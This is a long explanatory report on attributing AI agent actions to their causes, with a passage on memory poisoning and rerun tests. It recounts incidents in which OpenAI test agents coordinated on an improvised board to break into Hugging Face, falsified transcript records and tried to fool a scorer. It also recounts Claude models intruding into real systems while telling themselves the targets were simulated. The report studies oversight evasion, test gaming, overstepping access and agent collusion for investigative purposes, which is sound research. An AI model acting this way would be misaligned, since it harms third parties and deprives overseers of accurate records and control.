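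The writing rates are for models that manage their own memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in both columns.

The evidence that a memory was planted is in the earlier session, where the user asked about a document and the assistant saved a fact about the user that they had never mentioned. An investigator who opened only the later session would not see the document. They would see the assistant retrieve a memory about its user and follow it, which could look like good service. In some systems, a separate program reviews the conversation afterwards and writes the memories. The write then does not appear among the assistant's tool calls, so the investigator also needs that program's log.

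Failed attempts may also leave evidence. Pulipaka and colleagues found that Claude more often refused explicitly, while other models tended to ignore the attempt without comment. Investigators could therefore use a refusal in one agent's transcript to find a document that other agents had read and accepted as true.

### Whose goal was it?

Suppose the expenses agent's memory contains the line "file on Mondays so that claims miss the audit sample". The line states a goal as well as a schedule, and anyone reading it would suspect the agent. Session logs alone cannot show whether that suspicion is correct. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) applied a log-based method to 64 failures caused by planted memories, and the method attributed all 64 to the model.

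Provenance can separate the two explanations because they differ in what happened before the agent saved the line. If the line goes back to an email that gave the same advice, someone else supplied the goal. If the email contained only the audit schedule, and the words about missing the sample first appear in the agent's note, the agent added the goal itself. A planted goal calls for deleting the memory and checking what else it affected, but if the agent formed the goal, the model needs to be examined.

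Neither finding is conclusive. An agent that already wanted to avoid audits might save advice from a stranger's email because the advice suited it. Investigators could check this by giving the same email to fresh copies of the agent and seeing how many save the advice. If the logs trace the goal back only to the agent, it may still have come from a source that the software failed to record.

### Testing whether a memory mattered

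In Pulipaka and colleagues' related sessions, models left a retrieved memory unused between 11% and 58% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of memory. A log entry showing that a memory was retrieved is therefore weak evidence that it shaped the action. Establishing that it did requires knowing what would have happened without it. Wang and colleagues treat this as something to infer, for example by replaying the run or removing an item, rather than read from a log.

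A rerun test puts a number on it. For a memory *m* and an action *a*,

effect of *m* on *a* = P(*a* | context with *m*) − P(*a* | context without *m*)

where P(*a* | context) is the probability that the agent takes the action, given that context. Say a tester restores the expenses agent's context from the moment before it chose a day, and runs the model 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. The agent files on Monday in 18 of the runs with the note and in 3 of the runs without it. The estimated effect is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance is likely to move the estimate, is

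√(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20) ≈ 0.10

which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.55 to 0.95. The note almost certainly made a difference. Had the agent filed on Monday in 17 of the 20 runs without the note, the effect would have been 0.05, too small to distinguish from chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

The tester has to decide what counts as the action. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) points out that one action can contain several decisions with different origins. In the expenses claim, the amount may come from a receipt, the employee's name from a request and the day from the note. If the tester checks only whether the agent files a claim, the note may appear to have no effect, because the agent would have filed on some day anyway.

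The result also depends on where the test starts. If the agent has already written "avoid Friday" in its reasoning, deleting the note afterwards leaves its influence in place. If the tester deletes the note from the store instead of the context, the search may return another entry, and the test would then compare the note with its replacement rather than with no note.

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, looked for planted memories after an agent had done harm by removing each memory it had retrieved, replaying the run without it and measuring how much the harm fell. In one question-answering test with GPT-4o, planted entries made up a fifth of the store and the attack succeeded 70% of the time. Deleting the most frequently retrieved memories only reduced this to 67%, so retrieval counts barely helped identify the planted entries. Deleting memories by their replay scores reduced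 it to 32%, and adding a check for entries that contradicted similar ones reduced it to zero.

Once planted entries made up a quarter of the store, the combined method failed, and the attack still succeeded 60% of the time. Tan and colleagues explain that the planted memories had begun to support each other, so removing one left others to produce the same behaviour. The same problem arose with Louis and his two intended victims. If two notes both mention the Friday samples, the agent may still file on Monday 18 times in 20 when either is removed, and a tester who removes one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither affected the filing. Removing both together reveals the effect, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty retrieved memories form 190 pairs, and testing each pair 20 times would take 3,800 runs.

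### Do agents follow their stored experience?

Some agents save records of past tasks to do better on later ones. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents actually use what they save, across four designs for self-improving agents, 13 models and nine test environments. Some of the stored experience was raw step-by-step records of earlier successes, and the rest was condensed into general lessons. The researchers removed this material, scrambled it, or replaced it with text from unrelated tasks or meaningless symbols, and measured how well the agents performed.

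Tampering with raw experience usually made performance much worse, while tampering with the condensed lessons often made little difference, even for larger models. The gap was smaller on tests of specialist knowledge, where models could often rely on what they had learned in training.

One design stored only condensed lessons. Removing them lowered the success rate on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols had little effect, and success sometimes rose slightly. A block of text in that position seems to have helped regardless of its content. A tester who only removed the lessons would have concluded that the agent was following them. To show that an agent acted on a note's content, the tester has to change that content, as the swap of "Fridays" for "Mondays" does.

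Models often acted on the short planted memories that Pulipaka and colleagues studied, so these results don't mean that agents ignore short notes in general. Zhao and colleagues blame part of the neglect on lessons too vague to guide behaviour. A planted memory typically states a definite preference or instruction, and the note about Friday samples is also specific.

The two studies also measured different things. Zhao and colleagues mainly measured task success, which can stay the same even when an agent reaches the answer in a different way. Pulipaka and colleagues used a model to rate whether the assistant's behaviour reflected the memory, which can count a coincidental match as use of the memory. A rerun test on a particular action avoids both problems.

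### Sources an agent names afterwards

Asking the agent which note it relied on would be easier, but research on citations shows why its answer may be wrong. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguished whether a cited document supports a statement from whether the model relied on that document. A model can settle on its answer first and then attach a source that seems to fit, which they called post-rationalisation. They found that up to 57% of citations did not reflect reliance on the source.

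Khan and Bhuyan (2026) measured this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* with a version of the rerun test. They had a model answer a question from five passages and cite one of them. They then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and ran the model again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article was still available.

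Their measure is the probability that the model cites the altered passage minus the probability that it cites the same passage without the added words. The result was about 14% to 15% on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set based on web pages. Three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better overall than the model they started from. All four models were versions of Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to the much larger models that run many agents today.

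Subtracting the baseline rate matters because a high rate alone doesn't show that the added text had an effect. In one variant, models cited the altered passage between 79% and 90% of the time, but the researchers had chosen passages that the model was already citing elsewhere in its answer, so the rate without the added words was 100%. If anything, the added words made a citation less likely. Similarly, if an agent with the note files on Monday in 18 of 20 runs, the tester can't tell whether the note had an effect without knowing how often the agent files on Monday without it.

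An agent may cite its memory to explain an action, for example by saying it acted "based on my notes about audit timing." Wang and colleagues class such self-reports as the weakest evidence of provenance. They give investigators a good candidate for a rerun test, but investigators still need to run the test.

### Influence is not purpose

Even a large effect does not establish the agent's purpose. The expenses agent might have picked Monday to keep its claim out of the sample, or because it reasoned that the finance team would be busy with the samples on Fridays and would pay a Monday claim sooner. Removing the note could produce an effect of 0.75 in either case. Changing "Fridays" to "Mondays" in the note would not distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that the agent would then avoid Monday.

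The tester needs to change the note in a way that would make an agent with one purpose act differently from an agent with the other. For instance, the note could add that a computer draws the sample and that claims are paid equally fast every day. An agent that wanted quick payment would no longer have a reason to avoid Friday, but an agent dodging the audit would still have one. The extra words might influence the model in other ways, so a careful tester would try several wordings. Each rerun measures only influence, so the tester has to infer the purpose from which explanation fits the results as a whole.

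Reruns also require the original model and context. If the company has withdrawn or updated the model, tests on its successor provide only indirect evidence about the one that acted. The context is often missing too, as in the version of OpenClaw that Gruber and Hilgert examined. Tan and colleagues sometimes had to repeat the memory search to work out what an agent had retrieved, and they warn that without logs of retrieved memories the method may rank the wrong ones. Repeating the search may return different memories if the store has changed since the incident. Web pages and inboxes change too, so the tester should give the model the tool results recorded at the time instead of fetching them again.

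## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but hundreds of them organised the attack on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had nearly everything on the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, which were much better records than Scott Shambaugh had. But they could not run the main model again because OpenAI had blocked access to it, so they had to infer the agents' motives from what the agents had written at the time.

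Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests hacking ability. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, which means that many agents had tasks they could not complete honestly. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some for days. It switched off its usual safeguards against hacking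 to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

### A message board as shared memory

The agents installed software through Artifactory, a shared package store. One agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, had an impossible task and found that it could create folders there. About seven hours later, on the evening of 8 July, it used folder names to ask other agents for ideas. Within three hours of that request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

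The board served as a shared memory for many agents. Posting a message wrote to that memory, and reading one retrieved another agent's words into the reader's context. Agents also backed up their own notes there, because OpenAI's system sometimes reset an agent's container (the isolated computer environment it worked in) and returned the agent to an earlier state. After one reset, an agent found messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending. The reset had also removed that work from the agent's transcript, so the board held the only trace of it.

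About ten hours after the board began, a new agent asked PHASEONE10841 for its notes. The new agent had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the new agent could take over the research, and posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects. After reading the file, the new agent noted that it did not need to inspect a certain piece of source code because PHASEONE10841 had already done so. The new agent later became one of the board's main organisers and sent out hundreds of assignments.

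Few memory logs would record a handover this fully. The investigators had the text of the notes, proof that the successor read them, and a decision that the successor explained by referring to them. They would have to rerun the successor without the file to measure how much the notes affected that decision.

The agents had more trouble than the investigators in telling who had written a message, because anyone on the board could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators could search the transcripts for the point at which an agent had written a given message.

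#### What deleting the board did not remove

Agents had built a similar board before. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on 12 May left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a file it could not reach, and more notes followed until they amounted to a message board. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July, which cleared the messages, but the agents had built another board by 8 July.

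PHASEONE10841 could not have read the old messages, and it was unaware of a smaller board that other agents had started five hours before its own. The habit of leaving notes may instead have come from training, since OpenAI says the research model was being trained while agents had a board to use. Training changes a model's weights and leaves no entry in any memory log, so an investigator who traced every stored note to its source could still miss why so many agents began leaving notes.

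On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. The later agents' transcripts could show them finding and using this material, but an investigator would need the earlier agents' transcripts to learn who had made it and why.

OpenAI's staff had noticed the message-passing well before the attack. On 27 June, people responding to a security alert linked it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The records revealed the activity, but OpenAI concedes that its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the messages at the time.

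### Stealing answers or studying the scorer?

OpenAI gave its first public account on 21 July, a day after it had connected its agents to the break-in. OpenAI (2026) said the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had taken test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had worked out that Hugging Face held the solutions. OpenAI called its findings preliminary, but they fit the agents' actions well. The agents broke into a company that might have the answers and downloaded private benchmark files, as someone stealing answers would.

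Wijk and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the agents attacked Hugging Face more to learn how the ExploitGym scorer worked than to steal answers. Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they already had the answers. They held back from submitting them because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show them how to get past this check.

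The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag it had calculated. Someone who knew this but saw only the agents' actions would have struggled to explain why agents with the right answers went on to attack another company. The explanation depends on a false belief recorded only in the agents' reasoning and messages.

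Under the counterfactual definition of intent, obtaining flags cannot have been the agents' whole purpose, because they could already calculate any flag they wanted and attacked anyway. This is the closest the incident comes to a rerun test. The comparison is imperfect because a "solution" can also mean a working exploit for the specified flaw, which a calculated flag doesn't provide. An agent whose task was possible still had a reason to look for such an exploit.

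PHASEONE10841's successor provides a second such comparison. It hoped that Hugging Face's network was connected to the computers running the test programs, which would have let it swap in easier versions. The agents it sent to look found no connection, and it then seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent would behave this way if the connection was its goal. However, its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have finished its task or run out of budget.

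In both accounts, the agents' ultimate goal was to pass the test, and OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack as part of their effort to solve the evaluation tasks. The accounts differ on the agents' intermediate goal, which affects what a company should do next. Hiding benchmark answers more carefully would help against agents that steal answers, but it would do little against agents that already have the answers and are trying to learn how to fool the grader.

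### The motives of 100 agents

To put numbers on the motives, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its peak hour, between about 8 and 9 am UTC on 11 July. The AI analysts tagged every reason for joining that an agent seemed to have:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
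| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The tags overlap heavily. Since 97 agents had the first and 89 had the second, at least 86 had both, and the average agent had between three and four tags. The table therefore shows that nearly all the agents were interested in the scorer, but it can't show whether that interest drove the attack.

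The AI analysts also assigned each agent a primary motive. For about 60% it was understanding the scorer or getting its source code, and for roughly 30% it was finding solutions or other agents' runs. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart. Another agent's run might contain a solution, a clue about the scorer, or both, so an agent that wanted to read it could belong in either group. The researchers also had no time to inspect the classifications in detail. If the analysts had wrongly put 15 agents in the scorer group instead of the solutions group, the true split would be even.

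The 100 agents may not be typical of all 700 attackers either. They joined a few hours after an agent called 38148c had found a way to extract files from a Hugging Face server, when the attack was already the most exciting project on the board. Two days earlier, PHASEONE10841 had started the search for a way in by asking whether anyone had credentials for a restricted Hugging Face dataset, which contained another model's runs on a similar benchmark. Its reasons could easily differ from those of an agent that joined a crowd.

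Some agents had no definite plan. One, JAN183411, which became a leading coordinator of the attack, knew that another agent had already searched some of the available runs and found nothing. It went ahead partly because the logs might contain something new and partly because it could "help broader ecosystem". Wijk and colleagues report that many agents acted on a similarly vague hope of finding something interesting to share. Requiring one primary motive to be recorded for each agent would make such reasoning look more purposeful than it was.

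#### How generous were the agents?

The tag for helping peers is the least common in the table, yet agents often wrote about helping one another and ran experiments for the group that could ruin their own chances. This doesn't necessarily show that they valued the group above their own success, because many of these volunteers thought they had little to lose. They had already seen their calculated flag, which they called being "poisoned", and they expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did. One of them considered its large remaining budget, decided that its own prospects might be close to zero, and agreed to the sacrifice.

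Another agent, 49903, had more at stake. It had proposed a risky way to collect information about the scorer to benefit the board, and other agents tried it. Minutes before submitting, 49903 dropped the experiment itself because it judged the risk to its task too high for the likely benefit. A stated wish to help is better evidence of a motive when the agent expects to lose something by helping.

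There is also a simpler explanation for some of the cooperation. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. Testing that explanation was outside the investigation's scope.

#### Knowing that it was wrong

The transcripts are stronger evidence of what the agents knew. Many agents wrote that the attack was not part of their task. One argued for continuing anyway: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test, though they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this.

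An agent can knowingly take a forbidden action without aiming to do harm. Nothing in the motive table suggests that the agents wanted to damage Hugging Face. The damage was a side effect that they could foresee and accepted, like the damage to Alice's car in the example of Bob's insurance fire.

A few agents did set limits. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another suggested emailing the owner of a restricted dataset and asked the board for approval. 38148c vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), even though it had found the stolen credentials and the way into the server. Someone reading a log of its actions up to that point would have had no hint that it would object. But such scruples rarely changed what agents did. A scan of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none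 that tried.

### Missing records

The investigators checked how complete their transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely author of six more, but could not trace the last. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but only slightly over 90% of the activity itself. The second figure is lower because most of the transcripts were incomplete. Container resets had removed parts of some, and others appeared to stop early. With a sample of 100, the 93% figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

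The investigators' first two visits had given them a much less complete picture. OpenAI had initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it chose by searching for signs of the intrusion, but they contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. When the investigators asked for a broader set, OpenAI at first preferred to go ahead with the transcripts they had. It later provided nearly 1,200, which it selected by searching for use of the board. The investigators discovered only after receiving this larger set that agents had falsified some of their records. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which the incomplete set had led them to mistake for a stage of a large project, was the name of an agent.

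Timing was also hard to establish, because the transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for the actions in between. The investigators estimated those from timestamps an agent happened to see, for example in a website's response. In tests the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The order of events within one transcript doesn't depend on these estimates, but they matter for working out which of two agents had an idea first, or whether a post appeared before or after a similar decision elsewhere.

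At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think something external killed them. The coordinators therefore probably never submitted an answer, which would have been the most informative step, so nobody can see how they would have used what they had learned about the scorer.

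### Falsified records

About 7% of the transcripts (at least 96) contained falsified tool records, which showed a command or result that was not the real one. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They still undermine an assumption behind most audit trails, that the software records what an agent did and the agent cannot influence the record.

Wijk and colleagues had several reasons to think the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. Whenever they saw an agent reason about altering its transcript, the agent mentioned the scorer or evaluator. The agents believed a scorer would read their transcripts, so they had a strong motive to change what it would find. When one agent announced a successful test, another immediately asked whether the method could fake the capture of a flag.

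The agents also left their written reasoning unchanged, even though it openly described the cheating. An agent worried about human readers would have had good reason to change it. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged. The investigators don't know why the agents expected a scorer to ignore their reasoning, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning.

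This is a reason to trust the motive table more, since it depends mainly on the agents' reasoning and much less on their tool records. It also shows that such evidence is fragile. The reasoning may have been candid because the agents didn't expect it to be used against them, and later models might expect it to be.

Other evidence complicates the claim that the agents were not deceiving people. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies. One used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository at Hugging Face, and described the change as temporary diagnostics. Hugging Face's staff were the most likely readers of that description. In their scans, the investigators found that reasoning about evading human detection was rare and weak, but they caution that stronger examples could exist, especially if there were only a few.

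Wijk and colleagues could not rule out more serious falsification either, because a transcript that an agent had altered skilfully enough would look normal. They consider this unlikely because they would expect to see some attempts between crude tests and a perfect deception, and they found none. The argument is sensible, but their search missed some falsified records that they had found by other means, including PHASEONE10841's. Some agents also hoped to erase the evidence that they had seen their flag by causing a container reset, and if one succeeded, the reset might have erased the evidence of the attempt too.

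Agents may also have altered the board's messages before OpenAI copied them on 20 July. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. However, by 19 July agents had gained enough control of OpenAI's systems to make such changes feasible, and the investigators had no transcripts from that period.

Whether any of this was scheming depends partly on whom the agents were hiding from. The scorer was software, but its results were meant to inform OpenAI's researchers, so a false pass would have misled them too. An agent could have intended to fool only the scorer, either foreseeing that people would be misled or not thinking about people at all. The false entries are equally misleading to a human investigator in both cases.

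### An AI model as the analyst

The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), far more than three people could read in six days. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 in computing credits and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked the analysis where they could, but often had to rely on it without checking.

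They report several errors. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a figure, and they didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early scan for deception missed the falsified tool records. These are reliability problems, and more time for checking would have caught more of them.

A systematic bias would be harder to detect, and GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. When it wrote up the malicious change to Hugging Face's code, it didn't make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked another AI analyst to review the case, and it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too bad, since the agent had approval from the board. This second analyst was treating permission from fellow attackers as an excuse. Wijk and colleagues warn that their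 picture of the agents' reasoning may therefore be too charitable. The motive table could be affected too, because an analyst that accepts an agent's own explanation will tend to record the motive the agent would choose to give.

The wording of the question also made a large difference. A strict scan found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier, looser estimates, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, were around 50%. The 60% and 30% figures for primary motives came from a single attempt, so nobody knows how much different wording would have changed them. The investigators could not have read 100 whole transcripts, but they could have read the passages in which 30 of the agents decided to join, labelled the motives themselves, and counted how often their labels matched the model's.

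GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so it might deliberately protect other agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident that they would have caught one. One of them wrote in a post archived by The Code that they had no strong reason to expect sabotage. Repeating the main scans with a different company's model would at least reduce the chance that the model doing the analysis shares the tendencies of the agents under investigation.

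### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from the last week of it. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models were involved, what they did and how they reasoned. METR had wanted such investigations to also cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour, but the agreement left these out. It also left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

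Because of those omissions, the investigation could examine why agents joined this attack, but not whether they had a general tendency to act this way. In September, outsiders discovered that OpenAI agents working on another benchmark had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis, as Willison described in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026). That makes such a tendency look more likely. It also shows that agents can keep shared memory on a third party's website, and the developer's own logs may capture only part of it.

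The lack of access to the research model was probably the most serious limit. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun the model behind about 95% of the attackers. With access, they could have restored an agent's context from just before it joined the attack, added a reliable statement that the scorer checks only the flag, and seen whether it still joined. If the agent mainly wanted to understand the scorer, it should submit its flag and stop. OpenAI put the model into restricted storage instead of destroying it, so someone could still run this test if the company allowed it.

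OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased many of the more than one hundred quotations in their private version. It also withheld the agents' exact budgets and some context on how the research model was trained. Without the budgets, outsiders can't check how much an agent had left when it volunteered for a risky experiment. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

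Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought the terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage has already been destroyed and the investigators have only days to read thousands of pages of records (Fortune, 2026). His point about time is fair, because the results changed substantially with each visit and important checks remained undone at the end. The comparison to destroyed wreckage is less exact, since the main model still exists, OpenAI handed over more than a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, and it says it preserved the storage of the Artifactory system it took offline in July. Much of the evidence the investigators lacked still existed, but they did not have access to it.

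The investigators defend the arrangement as a strong precedent, noting that OpenAI extended the original two days to six, answered their questions openly and supplied more data when they asked. They took no payment apart from the computing credits. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. These concerns influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but the investigators stand by their conclusions.

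That admission is a reason to check which conclusions suited OpenAI. The finding that its agents were studying how to fool a grader is hardly more flattering than the original story about stolen answers, so a wish to please the company doesn't explain it well. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is more convenient for OpenAI. It also depends on AI scans that the investigators had little time to check, so researchers with longer access should examine it first.

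## How Anthropic revised its account of four intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check whether its Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. Some had, and they had broken into real organisations' systems. Unlike the investigators at OpenAI, Anthropic could still run the models involved. The reruns showed that part of its first published explanation was wrong.

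### The first explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation. All six were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company, in which the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden flag. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where to look.

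The six runs made up three incidents:

- **Claude Opus 4.7**, in four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.
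- **An unreleased research model** could no longer reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.

Anthropic judged the intrusions "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model in a test). By its account, the models had been told they were offline and assumed that what they found was part of the exercise. The company also found it encouraging that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting.

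### The runs that the first search missed

The July review used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, but the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered those runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. The model tried to end the task, but a fault in the harness prevented it, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information.

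Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes a later, much wider search. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Anthropic revised its July explanation in the same assessment. Most of the tests cover the first three incidents, because Anthropic had found the fourth too recently to study it as closely.

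### From "simulated" to harmless

The July explanation depended on a chain of inference:

1. The model wrote that the systems were simulated.
2. Therefore it believed they were simulated.
3. Therefore it meant no harm to anyone real.

The transcripts establish the first statement for Mythos 5 and for most of the research model's attack. The mistake came in the next step, inferring what the model believed from what it wrote. Anthropic now says it should have avoided "strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

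This doesn't prove that the models secretly knew the truth. A model might write "this is simulated" because the evidence persuaded it, because the claim gives it a reason to continue, or because it is repeating what it wrote earlier. The words in the transcript could be identical in all three cases.

A model's sincere belief that its targets were fake is also weak support for calling it harmless, because the model could still be at fault for ignoring good evidence that they were real.

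Opus 4.7 doesn't fit the chain, since it wrote that its target was a real website. It went ahead because it assumed the company was part of the exercise, so its mistake was about whether it had permission.

### The same evidence, out of context

Early on, Mythos 5 came close to recognizing that it was on the real internet. When it met PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real registry would be an attack and "NOT okay", then decided that it was probably on a simulated internet. It later tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open the email account required for PyPI registration. When security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 assumed they were scripted actors.

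To test whether the model could have recognised the evidence, Anthropic showed each tool call's result on its own to a separate instance of Mythos 5. These instances classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly did so for only three results (1%). It treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

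Some of that gap may be reasonable. The separate instances were asked a direct question, and they did not see the prompt's statement that there was no internet access. Anthropic also noted in July that designers of these exercises commonly add realistic details. It would help to know how often the instances would classify results from a genuine simulation as real. Still, a drop from 79% to 1% is hard to explain by one sentence in the prompt, especially once the model was interacting with payment processors and outside email providers.

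The research model did better. It spent a long stretch testing whether the internet was real, and in its reasoning during that period it classed 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% for separate instances. It still concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time, so the original error was not due to chance.

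### Questions inserted into the run

Anthropic also cut off the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and added a message asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to publish the package, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went online, at around action 1,400, even though the model had encountered more evidence of the risk along the way.

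Compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, also affected the answers. Acknowledgement fell to near zero after the first summary, at about action 870, then rose to roughly 40% after the second, at about action 1,690. Anthropic reports these changes but doesn't explain them. Comparing each summary with the text it replaced might show what had changed. An investigator who questioned the model at only one point could easily mistake the effect of a summary for a settled belief.

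Acknowledgement also depended on how Anthropic asked the question, rising from 13% to 27% when the answer was described as a private note that operators would not read. Where the model admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases the model withdrew the admission and wrote that everything was simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or scale back. In one exchange, it had estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that estimate "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less.

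Anthropic concludes that contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of the model's beliefs. It also leaves open the possibility that the model had no stable estimate and produced one to suit each question.

### Reruns with altered evidence

Questioning Mythos 5 could only produce more statements from it, so Anthropic also tested whether the belief it stated affected what it did. Anthropic restarted the model from just before it committed to the PyPI plan, changed the preceding text to make the setting look more real or more fake, and let the model continue for five turns. Another Claude model supplied the tool results.

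| Evidence added | Model wrote that the target might be real | Model acted outside its test environment |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 11% | About 45% |
| Signs of a real system | 88% | About 45% |
| Signs of a simulation | Almost never | About 45% |

If the model had gone ahead only because it thought the target was simulated, signs that the target was real should have made it more cautious. Those signs changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on its actions. A rerun from slightly earlier, before the model had done anything harmful, gave a similar result.

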